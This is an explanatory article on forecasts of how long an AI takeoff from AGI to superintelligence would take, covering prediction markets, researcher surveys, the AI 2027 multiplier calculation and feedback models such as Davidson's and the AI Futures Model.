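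The remaining obstacles have little to do with how capable AI is in general. A company has to decide that an old Atari game is worth the effort, and somebody has to test a single system under the right conditions. The limit on SAT exams in the training data may also be hard to meet, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2029. If the clock had started in February 2026, when reportedly only the game was missing, the takeoff would have lasted 35 months. If no company successfully tries the game until September 2027, the same takeoff lasts 16 months. If that doesn't happen until 2030, the takeoff's measured length is negative.

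The definition can also make the interval too long. An AI that passes these few tests may still be far below human level at most work, in which case the interval starts too early and includes years of progress that Bostrom would have placed before the takeoff. We can't correct a figure such as 28 months for either error without knowing which one the forecaster had in mind.

A stricter definition of AGI would help only if people accepted it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines statements made after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, and the AGI Society found no generally accepted test. By Huang's and Brockman's account, the takeoff interval has already begun, but on Metaculus it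 has not. Traders in a very small market on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts, gave a 76% chance that even the stronger AGI question's criteria would prove too weak.

### Asking for a fast takeoff by a certain date

Manifold's users have also bet on takeoff itself. The market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as superintelligence arriving within six months of AGI and causing major disruption within the same six months. Mass layoffs or solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics or physics would count as disruption. In early 2025, traders put the chance of a fast takeoff before 2030 at 42%, and a year later they put it at 20%.

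This large price move may reflect expectations of later AGI rather than slower takeoff, because the other option, "After 2030 / Never", covers both a two-month takeoff in 2035 and one that lasts 40 years. The market also had only around 20 participants, and its prices were inconsistent, with the two options at 42% and 76% in early 2025, a total of 118%.

Another question on Manifold relies on polls instead of a definition of AGI. Each month, users answer a poll on whether weak AGI exists, and a similar one on superintelligence. Bettors predict whether the superintelligence poll will get more yes than no answers within six months of the AGI poll first doing so.

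This gives both milestones a date that nobody can dispute, but the interval between them measures how quickly a particular group of people changes its mind. If the users are slow to accept that AGI has arrived and are then impressed by the next model, they could record a takeoff of six months when it really took three years.

### What AI researchers answered

Surveys of researchers usually ask for the chance that a takeoff will finish within a fixed time, which is easier to answer than a question about the whole distribution of possible durations. An early example is Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of 170 people published as a book chapter in 2016. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two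 years of HLMI and 75% within 30 years.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked a similar question of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They got 352 replies, a 21% response rate. Their definition of HLMI is more demanding because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after HLMI was again 10%, with quartiles of 1% and 25%. The median chance of explosive improvement in the world's technology over the same two years was 20%, with quartiles of 5% and 50%.

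When Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents, the two-year figure for vastly superhuman AI was still 10%, and the 30-year figure was 60%.

These answers imply a rough median interval. A smooth curve through 10% at two years and 75% at 30 years reaches 50% after about eleven years, or about eighteen if the 30-year figure is 60%. The latest Metaculus forecast gives nearly half of the probability to less than two years, even though its interval should be longer because it starts from weak AGI, a much lower bar than HLMI.

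The difference may be partly due to timing, because the researchers answered years before the latest Metaculus forecasts. Self-selection may also contribute, because people choose to forecast on Metaculus when a question interests them. Grace and colleagues instead invited everyone who had published at the conferences and did not mention the subject in the invitation. The people who replied differed only slightly from those who did not in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, but Grace and colleagues could not compare the two groups' opinions about AI.

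Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The second question is logically very similar to the first, since it concerns whether machines *could* do each job better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years.

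The answers about AI research are even stranger. Researchers expected it to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied, for AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job. HLMI can do that job by definition, yet subtracting these dates would imply that AI will surpass people at every task several decades before it surpasses them at AI research.

The gap persisted in the largest survey of the series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and of full automation of labour by 2116, down from 2164. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for full automation to the time needed to deploy AI in the economy. Respondents may have assumed this, although the definition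 Grace and colleagues printed in 2017 requires only that the machines could be built.

If a change of wording can move a forecast date by 70 years or more, the 10% figure for a two-year takeoff also deserves some caution. But the figure was the same in three surveys with different samples and two definitions of HLMI, so the wording or sample of one questionnaire is unlikely to explain it.

The more recent expert panels have not been asked for the interval. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest in late 2025, with a round of questions on AI research designed to explore whether AI that improves AI would cause capabilities to explode. The questions, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, covered benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but not how long AI would take to go from one level of general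 ability to another. In the 2026 round, the institute asked for the date of AGI but not for what would follow.

The benchmark answers give some idea of how well the panel judges the pace of progress. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, though on a small sample. It solved five of fifteen problems, and earlier models had together solved three. The experts also expected AGI around 2050, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research in 2027.

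## Calculating the interval from human research time and AI speedup

Forecasters can also calculate the milestone interval instead of asking people to guess it. The best-known calculation is the one behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland split the takeoff into three steps: from Superhuman Coder (SC) to Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), from SAR to Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), and from SIAR to superintelligence (ASI). For each step they converted human-only research time into calendar time by dividing it by AI's speedup of the work, the progress multiplier:

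calendar time = human-only time / average progress multiplier

They assumed that SC arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and that the company gets no more computing power afterwards, so all further progress comes from better software. Their median estimate for the length of the whole takeoff was about one year. The group has since moved to the more elaborate model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), but the older calculation is simple enough to check by hand.

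### What the multiplier measures

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. In the comparison without AI, researchers can still experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data, but AI cannot choose the experiments or write the code. The comparison uses the number of human researchers projected from normal hiring, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, with no change in its AI.

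Kokotajlo and Lifland account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out in the human-only time, not in the multiplier. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that an AI that would speed up today's research a million times might still make very little progress if software were already close to its limits. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier is therefore valid only if the humans and the AI start from the same point. In the takeoff forecast they do, because the human-only time from SC to SAR is how long people would take if they already had an SC but could not use it for research. The group's separate forecast of when SC would arrive did not ensure this, and Lifland says the mistake made the forecast's rate of progress too fast.

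### From 118 human years to one calendar year

The human-only medians add up to 118 years:

| Step | Human-only time: median (80% range) | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

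In the step from SC to SAR, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds. A footnote in the forecast specifies that it rises exponentially. Suppose this means that it grows by the same proportion with each equal share of the work. After a fraction p of the work, the multiplier is then 5 × 5^p, which is 5 at the start, about 11 halfway through and 25 at the end. If humans alone would need H years, the calendar time is

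T = H ∫₀¹ dp / (5 × 5^p) = (H / 5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5

For H = 4, T is about 0.4 years, or just under five months. The step would take nearly ten months if the multiplier stayed at 5, and about two months if it were 25 from the beginning. The average multiplier over the step is about 10.

The published median is 0.3 years because it includes the 15% chance that the gap is zero, which lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and T to 0.34 years.

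That match alone does not confirm the interpolation rule. Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the multiplier as rising "over time", and if it grew exponentially with calendar time instead of with work done, T would be 0.27 years, which also rounds to 0.3. Their 90th percentile shows that the multiplier rises with work done. The human-only time at that point is about 9.6 years, which gives 0.96 calendar years under that rule and less than 0.8 if the multiplier rises with calendar time, and the published figure is 0.95.

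The same formula gives average multipliers of about 64 for SAR to SIAR and 594 for SIAR to ASI, and it reproduces both published medians. The three medians add up to about 0.8 years (10 months), but the median date for ASI is 13 months after SC. Medians can't be reliably added or subtracted. Each step could take far longer than its median but cannot take less than zero time, so the total tends to exceed the sum of the medians.

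### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to run next. They then guessed how much this faster coding would speed up the rest of the work. A company could concentrate its computing power on one project at a time (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and catch bugs before they wasted a run (1.2 to 2 times). With two smaller adjustments, the product was 5.8, and they settled on 5. Extending this method to SAR gave a multiplier of 417. They rejected that as too high, and acknowledged that it was also evidence against the 5.

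Their figure of 25 for SAR relies on surveys instead. They began with employees who work 30 times faster but get no extra computing power. From a poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted by judgment, they estimated that research with a tenth of the computing power would go 40% as fast. They extended this to a thirtieth of the computing power and got 22%, which gave a speedup of about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and a speedup of nearly 8.) They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then reduced the result to 26 because identical AIs would share blind spots.

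Kokotajlo and Lifland also used a survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster progress would be with 30 copies of everyone, each working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20, averaging around 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it from overall progress to software progress, multiplied it by 2.5 to account for the quality of the workers, and got 24. The agreement between 24 and 26 surprised them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from their survey of eight friends in the industry.

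Greenblatt and Lifland reach a similar multiplier with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company that has only a week to work but can use as much computing power in that week as an ordinary company uses in a year. It has a fifth of the ordinary company's staff and nobody of above-median ability. They guess that the ordinary company could match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. A company whose AI workers were all as good as the best humans, 50 times as numerous and 50 times as fast, should then outpace the ordinary company by at least a similar factor, and Greenblatt's best guess is a factor of 20.

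This argument fails if today's companies are near the point where extra labour stops helping. For example, a wheat farm that loses nearly all its water will lose most of its crop, but a hundred times more water won't produce a hundred times more wheat. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is near that point. The computing power available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, so it would be a coincidence if labour and computing power were in balance right now.

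No researchers above the SAR level exist to survey, so the later multipliers are extrapolated. The SIAR's multiplier of 250 is the SAR's 25 multiplied by ten, and the factor of ten is extrapolated from the survey of human researchers. A similar extrapolation for ASI implied a further rise of about 18 times, which Kokotajlo and Lifland cut to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

### Human-only time and its long tail

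The human-only times have even less evidence behind them. For SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities:

- **The first SC is already a SAR, or very nearly (15%).** The step takes no time.
- **The AI needs new training tasks, but these require no more computing power than the SC did (25%).** Humans would take about 2 years.
- **The new training tasks require much more computing power (30%).** Humans would first have to make the software more efficient, which would take about 5 years.
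- **The AI needs a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data (30%).** This would also take about 5 years.

Lifland told AXRP that these human-only estimates were probably the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

For SAR to SIAR, the forecast uses a rule for diminishing returns in which each doubling of cumulative research improves AI's research ability by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a total of 10 years of research by the time AI matches a company's median researcher, and 5 more years to reach SAR, which increases the total by half. SIAR is twice as far beyond SAR as SAR is beyond the median researcher, so the total has to grow by half twice more, first to 22.5 years and then to about 34, which takes another 19 years of research.

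This rule greatly magnifies uncertainty. The range for the 5-year estimate was 1 to 25 years. At 1 year, the step from SAR to SIAR takes 2.3 human-only years, and at 25 years it takes nearly 400. Applying the same rule to the step from SIAR to ASI, whose size is also uncertain, produces the upper bound of a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was probably too high, but could imagine progress slowing dramatically if a company had to rely on software improvements alone.

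The simulation treats each multiplier as a known number, so dividing by it shortens these ranges but leaves the ratio between their upper and lower ends unchanged. Dividing 2.3 and 380 years by 64 gives about two weeks and six years. The forecast lists the upper figure as 56 years, apparently by mistake, since it also puts the 90th percentile for SIAR in 2034. For the whole takeoff, the 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years.

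Uncertainty about the multipliers would widen the range further. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey-based calculation gave a 90% range of 8 to 139 for the SAR multiplier. If it were 8 and the later multipliers shrank in proportion, the three median steps would add up to about two years. If it were 139, they would add up to less than four months.

On the other hand, the slowest outcomes are probably too slow. Holding computing power fixed is a reasonable simplification for a takeoff that lasts a year, but over several decades companies would build many more data centres.

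### Amdahl's law

One objection to multipliers in the hundreds or thousands comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction s of a job cannot go any faster, the whole job can speed up by at most a factor of 1/s, however fast the rest becomes. For a multiplier of 25, at most 4% of the original work can stay at human speed, and for a multiplier of 2,000, at most 0.05%, or about one hour in a working year.

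Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simple version of this objection. They replied that AI can make research more productive as well as quicker. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI could not speed it up at all, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments.

Steve Newman found this reply inadequate. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, he points out that developing AI also involves tasks such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that good choices in one area cannot make up for every delay in the others. He describes a speedup of 2,000 as "pricing to perfection". He also objects that the forecast rests on a series of guesses, each dependent on the one before, so the final answer deserves less confidence than any single step.

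The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that the milestones already account for the slowest step. A SAR must outperform the best human researchers at any task that would otherwise delay the work. An AI that writes excellent code but needs people to clean its data is not yet a SAR. A SAR also works 30 times as fast as those researchers, so no essential research task still proceeds at human speed. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this reading and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

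Greenblatt's reply supports the multipliers but implies longer human-only times, because an AI that has to be good at every part of AI development is harder to build. Newman said that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. If humans would need 10 years to get from SC to SAR instead of 4, that step alone would take a calendar year.

A definition also cannot remove limits that have nothing to do with an AI's abilities. A SAR might design a month-long training run in minutes, but the run would still take a month on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this shortage of computing power in their multipliers, and they expect AI to ease it through better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. One reply that Newman quotes suggests that much better taste and flawless execution could make the same computing power more than 100 times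 as useful. Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

### FutureSearch's slower estimates

For *AI 2027*, four forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3, with an upper bound of 2.1 years instead of 0.95. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) explains that real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to give results, and that researchers need to know a lot about their organisation and colleagues. In 0.3 years, a team has time for about fifteen week-long experiments in a row, or three month-long ones.

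For SAR to SIAR, three of the FutureSearch forecasters gave a median of one calendar year, again longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. They expected the research to be easier, with a human-only median of 11.5 years instead of 19, but expected AI to speed it up much less. Dividing the human-only median by the calendar median suggests an average multiplier of roughly 12, compared with 64 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation. The AI Futures Project has since added a delay to its newer model for the training needed to put software improvements to use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

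## Models in which each advance speeds the next

For the *AI 2027* calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland made a separate guess for each milestone of how much AI would speed up research. A feedback model instead calculates the speedup at each step of a simulation. More capable AI does more of the research, which makes AI more capable still, and the cycle repeats until AI reaches the last milestone. The milestone interval then depends mainly on how fast AI gets better at research and how fast the research gets harder.

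### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson published a detailed model of this kind in 2023. He defines takeoff as the period between 20% and 100% automation, so he first had to estimate how much more effective compute it would take to train AI at the 100% level than at the 20% level. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

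He had only weak evidence for this number. OpenAI had used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would then be about 100,000-fold. He got a smaller estimate from human brains. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 points. That seemed enough to get from a fifth of tasks to all of them, which would make the gap only 10- to 100-fold. But the comparison with brains doesn't account for AI's uneven abilities. AI might automate 20% of tasks by exploiting its speed and memory while remaining far from able to do the rest.

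To find out how quickly developers would cross the gap, Davidson split effective compute into three parts:

effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

AI can increase all three. Useful AI attracts investment, and Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. The share of the world's AI computing power used for the largest training run would then roughly triple each year until it reached a ceiling. AI also expands the economy, which leaves more to spend. Money and AI labour then improve chips and algorithms. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, while the same increase for software research produced only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

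How much does AI help when it can do only some of the research? If it takes over a fraction x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labour. Research speeds up by at least that factor as long as AI keeps pace on its own tasks. If AI does its tasks in unlimited quantities, research speeds up more, but the human tasks still hold it back. Under Davidson's best guess about how severe this bottleneck is, the most that research can speed up is 1/(1 − x)³:

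| Share of tasks AI has automated | Minimum speedup | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | about 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

Amdahl's law would allow no more than Davidson's minimum. His figures are higher because he assumed that plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work.

Davidson's simplest calculation, which left out automation, had effective compute growing about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later, so the 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years to cross. A more careful simulation took about 12 years without automation and five with it. When he ran the model many times with randomly drawn parameter values, the median takeoff was about three years. It was shorter partly because many of the runs had smaller gaps, since the gap can't be large if training AGI takes little more compute than developers already use. In some runs,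 AI research was also easier to automate than other work.

Davidson adjusted these results for factors missing from the model, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in deployment. He estimated a probability of about 25% that takeoff would take less than one year, 50% that it would take less than three years and 80% that it would take less than ten. For research tasks alone, his estimates for the same periods were about 10%, 30% and 70%.

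The blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces Davidson's rough calculation of how fast the software loop might run once AGI exists. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the work has become 100 times harder by the time of AGI, a doubling takes four million researcher-years. The computing power that trained the AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it. Davidson put the first doubling at about a month, though dividing four million researcher-years by 100 million copies gives about two weeks.

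That calculation treats 100 million workers as 100 million times as productive as one. In practice, some tasks must be done in order, and training runs and chip factories take time however many AIs there are. Davidson's model includes penalties for both problems. The blogger found that most changes to the settings moved the date of AGI but still produced the acceleration. It disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing, or if the slowest tasks held up nearly everything else. He doubted that such extreme settings matched real economies, but acknowledged that a workforce of 100 million AI researchers would be unusual.

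The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 minor ones, and their values are all educated guesses at best, as the blogger also points out. Computing power and algorithms have already improved faster than Davidson assumed. His median date for AGI was 2043, but according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

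The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 also tracks effective compute, but it divides AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. The distinction matters because AI that writes code faster lets a company try more experiments, while AI with better taste gets more out of each one. The model multiplies the two together:

research effort = experiments completed × research taste

**Automating coding.** The forecasters estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task they thought an AC could handle. Before that point, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, so the company runs more experiments and software improves faster, which lets AI take over the remaining tasks sooner.

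The feedback is fairly weak at this stage. In the model, 100 times as much parallel coding labour has only about the same effect as a tenfold increase in speed, because coders interfere with one another's work. Experiments also need chips, which faster coding does not supply. Before AI can fully automate coding, it speeds up research much less in this model than in the group's earlier timelines model. This change accounted for about two years of a five-year delay in the predicted date of the Superhuman Coder (SC).

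**Automating research taste.** The next stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The forecasters set the taste of a company's median researcher at 1, and that of a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues at about 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and in the model, AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. At first this hardly changes the company's average taste, since AI replaces only the weakest researchers. Once AI is better than nearly everyone, the average rises as fast as AI's taste.

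The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the first AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves afterward. If AI developed taste and coding ability together, the first AC would be close to a SAR and the stage would be short.

**Full automation.** After SAR, the company no longer needs human researchers, and AI's improving taste becomes the main source of faster progress. The forecasters assume that each extra standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by the same factor. The Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), which is three times as far above the median as the best human, would then get about 50 times (3.7³) as much from each experiment as the median researcher. A survey with twelve responses suggests that the rule holds reasonably well among human researchers, but nobody knows whether it holds so far beyond them.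 The model also slows progress as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

In some simulations, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence (ASI) within months. In others, the acceleration fades and AI needs more computing power to reach it. The model mainly simulates AI research, so the date of ASI, and therefore the length of the whole takeoff, depends on a conversion from research ability to general ability that the forecasters call very rough.

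### Whether each doubling is faster than the last

A feedback loop does not have to accelerate. AI may keep getting better at research while the remaining problems get harder even faster. The AI Futures Project summarises this with a ratio, b, which compares successive doublings of the amount by which AI speeds up research:

b = time taken by one doubling / time taken by the doubling before it

Progress accelerates if b is less than 1 and slows if it is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

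| b | Length of each doubling (months) | Total for five doublings | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 | 45 months | 156 months |

The second five doublings take less than three months in total at b = 0.7, but more than nine years at b = 1.2. At b = 0.7, the total time for all doublings never passes 20 months, however many are added, so AI would become infinitely capable within that time if nothing else stopped it. A forecaster who saw only the first doubling could not tell which case applied, and the length of the second doubling would differ by only three months between the two cases.

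The value of b comes from two quantities. Let m be how many times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Let β be how many times research effort must double, over the same stretch, to keep software improving at a constant rate. By the time taste has doubled once, software efficiency has doubled 1/m times, and the effort needed has doubled β/m times. The next doubling of taste therefore takes

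b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last. If m is larger than β, AI improves faster than the problems get harder, and b is below 1. If the problems never got harder, β would be 0 and b would be 0.5, the lowest value the model allows.

In the AI Futures Project's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2. With research taste as the only driver, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But the forecasters were very uncertain about both β and m. Doublings got faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* calculation, where b was about 0.7.

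The difference from *AI 2027* comes mostly from how quickly AI's taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland originally derived the strength of the feedback from their guess about how long people would take to get from SC to SAR. For the new model, the group looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This gives the estimate some basis in data, although AI may not improve at choosing experiments as quickly as it did at those other skills.

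### From full automation of coding to superintelligence

A median b of 1.2 does not rule out a short takeoff in most simulations, because b leaves out growth in computing power and further gains from coding, which the full model includes. With Lifland's parameters, AI went from AC to ASI in less than one year in 26% of simulations and in less than three years in 43%. Doublings driven by taste alone accelerated in only 38% of simulations, so some takeoffs finished within three years without that acceleration.

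The median simulation took about five years. Lifland's own forecast was much shorter, at about two years, with a 30% chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than three. He gave two main reasons for departing from the model:

- AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, and eventually the rest of the economy. This takes longer than improving software, but he thought a year might be enough for it to make a substantial difference.
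- A company with an enormous supply of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need more thought and fewer chips.

The first reason matters most when the software feedback is weak, because the takeoff then lasts long enough for new chip factories to contribute. That is why Lifland raised the three-year figure by 17 percentage points and the one-year figure by only four. He also thought that unknown mistakes in the model probably made its takeoffs too fast, but he gave more weight to the reasons for raising the figures.

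Kokotajlo made similar adjustments and had a median of about 1.5 years. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and did not expect the coming year to bring much evidence about takeoff. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that point than evidence about particular parameters. He wanted to think further about, among other things, delays from steps that must happen in sequence, since the main obstacle in the model was a shortage of computing power.

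In the new model, 38% of simulated takeoffs measured from SC, the starting point of the *AI 2027* calculation, were at least as fast as the old median of about a year. The share of simulations with accelerating doublings is also 38%, by coincidence. The new model produces fewer very fast takeoffs than the old one. It also produces fewer very slow ones, because companies keep adding computing power even when software progress slows.

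### Software alone, and the delay from retraining

Davidson and Houlden studied a narrower question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more computing power. They based their estimate mainly on how quickly AI developers have reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance, and they expressed AI improvements as additional workers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure because it expects taste to drive most of any such explosion.

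In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. At five doublings, each would take about 87% (2^(−1/5)) as long as the one before.

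His 2023 model gives the same figure if AI's research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency 1.25 times, so the available labour grows slightly faster than the difficulty of the work. The pace of progress then doubles after 1/(1 − 1/1.25) = 5 doublings of efficiency.

This 87% isn't directly comparable with a b of 1.2, because the 87% refers to doublings of software efficiency and b refers to doublings of AI's research speedup. But in either unit, software progress without new chips speeds up in Davidson's median case and slows down in the AI Futures Project's. The outcome depends largely on whether more efficient software works like adding researchers, or whether a lack of chips for experiments means that only better choices help.

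Davidson's note covers a delay that simple feedback models leave out. When researchers find a better algorithm, they may have to train a new AI from scratch before they can benefit from it. Training a leading AI took about three months when he wrote the note, so a takeoff of a few months would leave time for only one or two new generations.

Companies can shorten the training delay by accepting less improvement in each generation. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable AI with half the computation, and perhaps in half the time. In Davidson's median case, five doublings of efficiency double the pace of software research, and a sixth doubling halves the training time. The complete cycle therefore needs six doublings to run twice as fast, instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

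That calculation assumes that companies have been shortening training runs all along. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI automates AI research while training still takes 100 days. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency goes to infinity in his model:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
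|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also starts with much faster doublings. Retraining doubles or triples the length of the explosion in nearly every case. Davidson concluded that the explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs had become much shorter beforehand or AI could improve a great deal without being retrained. The second condition is realistic, since developers can give an existing AI better tools or make it cheaper to run.

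Lifland and colleagues added retraining to the AI Futures Model in August 2026. In the earlier version, each software improvement took effect immediately. The revised model simulates the leading AI's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast takeoff less likely.

Other changes in the same update had the opposite effect. After seeing early results from a forthcoming evaluation of AI's research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of taste's rate of improvement by about 10%. He also raised the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else changed, these two revisions would increase m by about 16% and lower the median b from 1.2 to roughly 1.07. Increasing m by less than another 10% would lower the median b to 1, so modest changes in the evidence about taste can determine whether the median case accelerates.

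Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo for the August forecast, limited the time from AC to TED-AI, the expert-level milestone. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations to account for unknown steps that cannot be rushed. He also set a maximum to account for automated chip production. It was two, five or ten years, depending on the simulation, and some simulations had none. These limits make the forecast more plausible, but they come from his judgment rather than the feedback loop.

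### METR's criticism and the new anchors

A METR researcher thought the AI Futures Model relied too heavily on METR's own time-horizon data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, points to a parameter that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing it could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049.

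The reason is the same arithmetic that makes b so important. Suppose AC is 16 doublings of the time horizon away and the first doubling takes five months. If every doubling takes five months, AC arrives in less than seven years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AC arrives in about three and a half years, and if each takes 10% more, it arrives in 15 years. A few years of noisy measurements may not distinguish these trends.

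The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's alternative has eight. It leaves out time horizons and research taste. It also assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research, and that the remaining human tasks limit the rest as strictly as Amdahl's law requires. If AI has automated a fraction f of the tasks, then

research output ∝ (human labour / (1 − f))^α × computing power^ζ

The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. But if α is 0.25, which is within METR's range, the extra labour makes research only about three times as productive. Growth in computing power therefore contributes more than growth in labour, and software efficiency rises very quickly without the runaway acceleration that occurs when b is below 1.

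Even so, METR's median date for 99% automation was late 2032, and projected research output in 2035 was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Very rapid progress therefore doesn't require AI to replace every researcher or acquire superhuman research taste. The note forecasts when AI will automate research, but not how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. Because the model leaves out research taste, it can't represent the feedback that drives the fastest takeoffs.

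METR's criticism is also mainly about the start of the takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, time horizons keep growing after AC but no longer affect the results directly. The interval from AC to ASI is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves, so dating AC more accurately would still leave the length of the takeoff uncertain.

Lifland and colleagues accepted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as an anchor, the evidence used to set how capable an AC must be. They disagreed about which time horizon an AC needed and were unsure whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026 they added two more anchors: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster combined the three with their own weights, and the group preferred the programming speedup, partly because its size at AC was easier to estimate.

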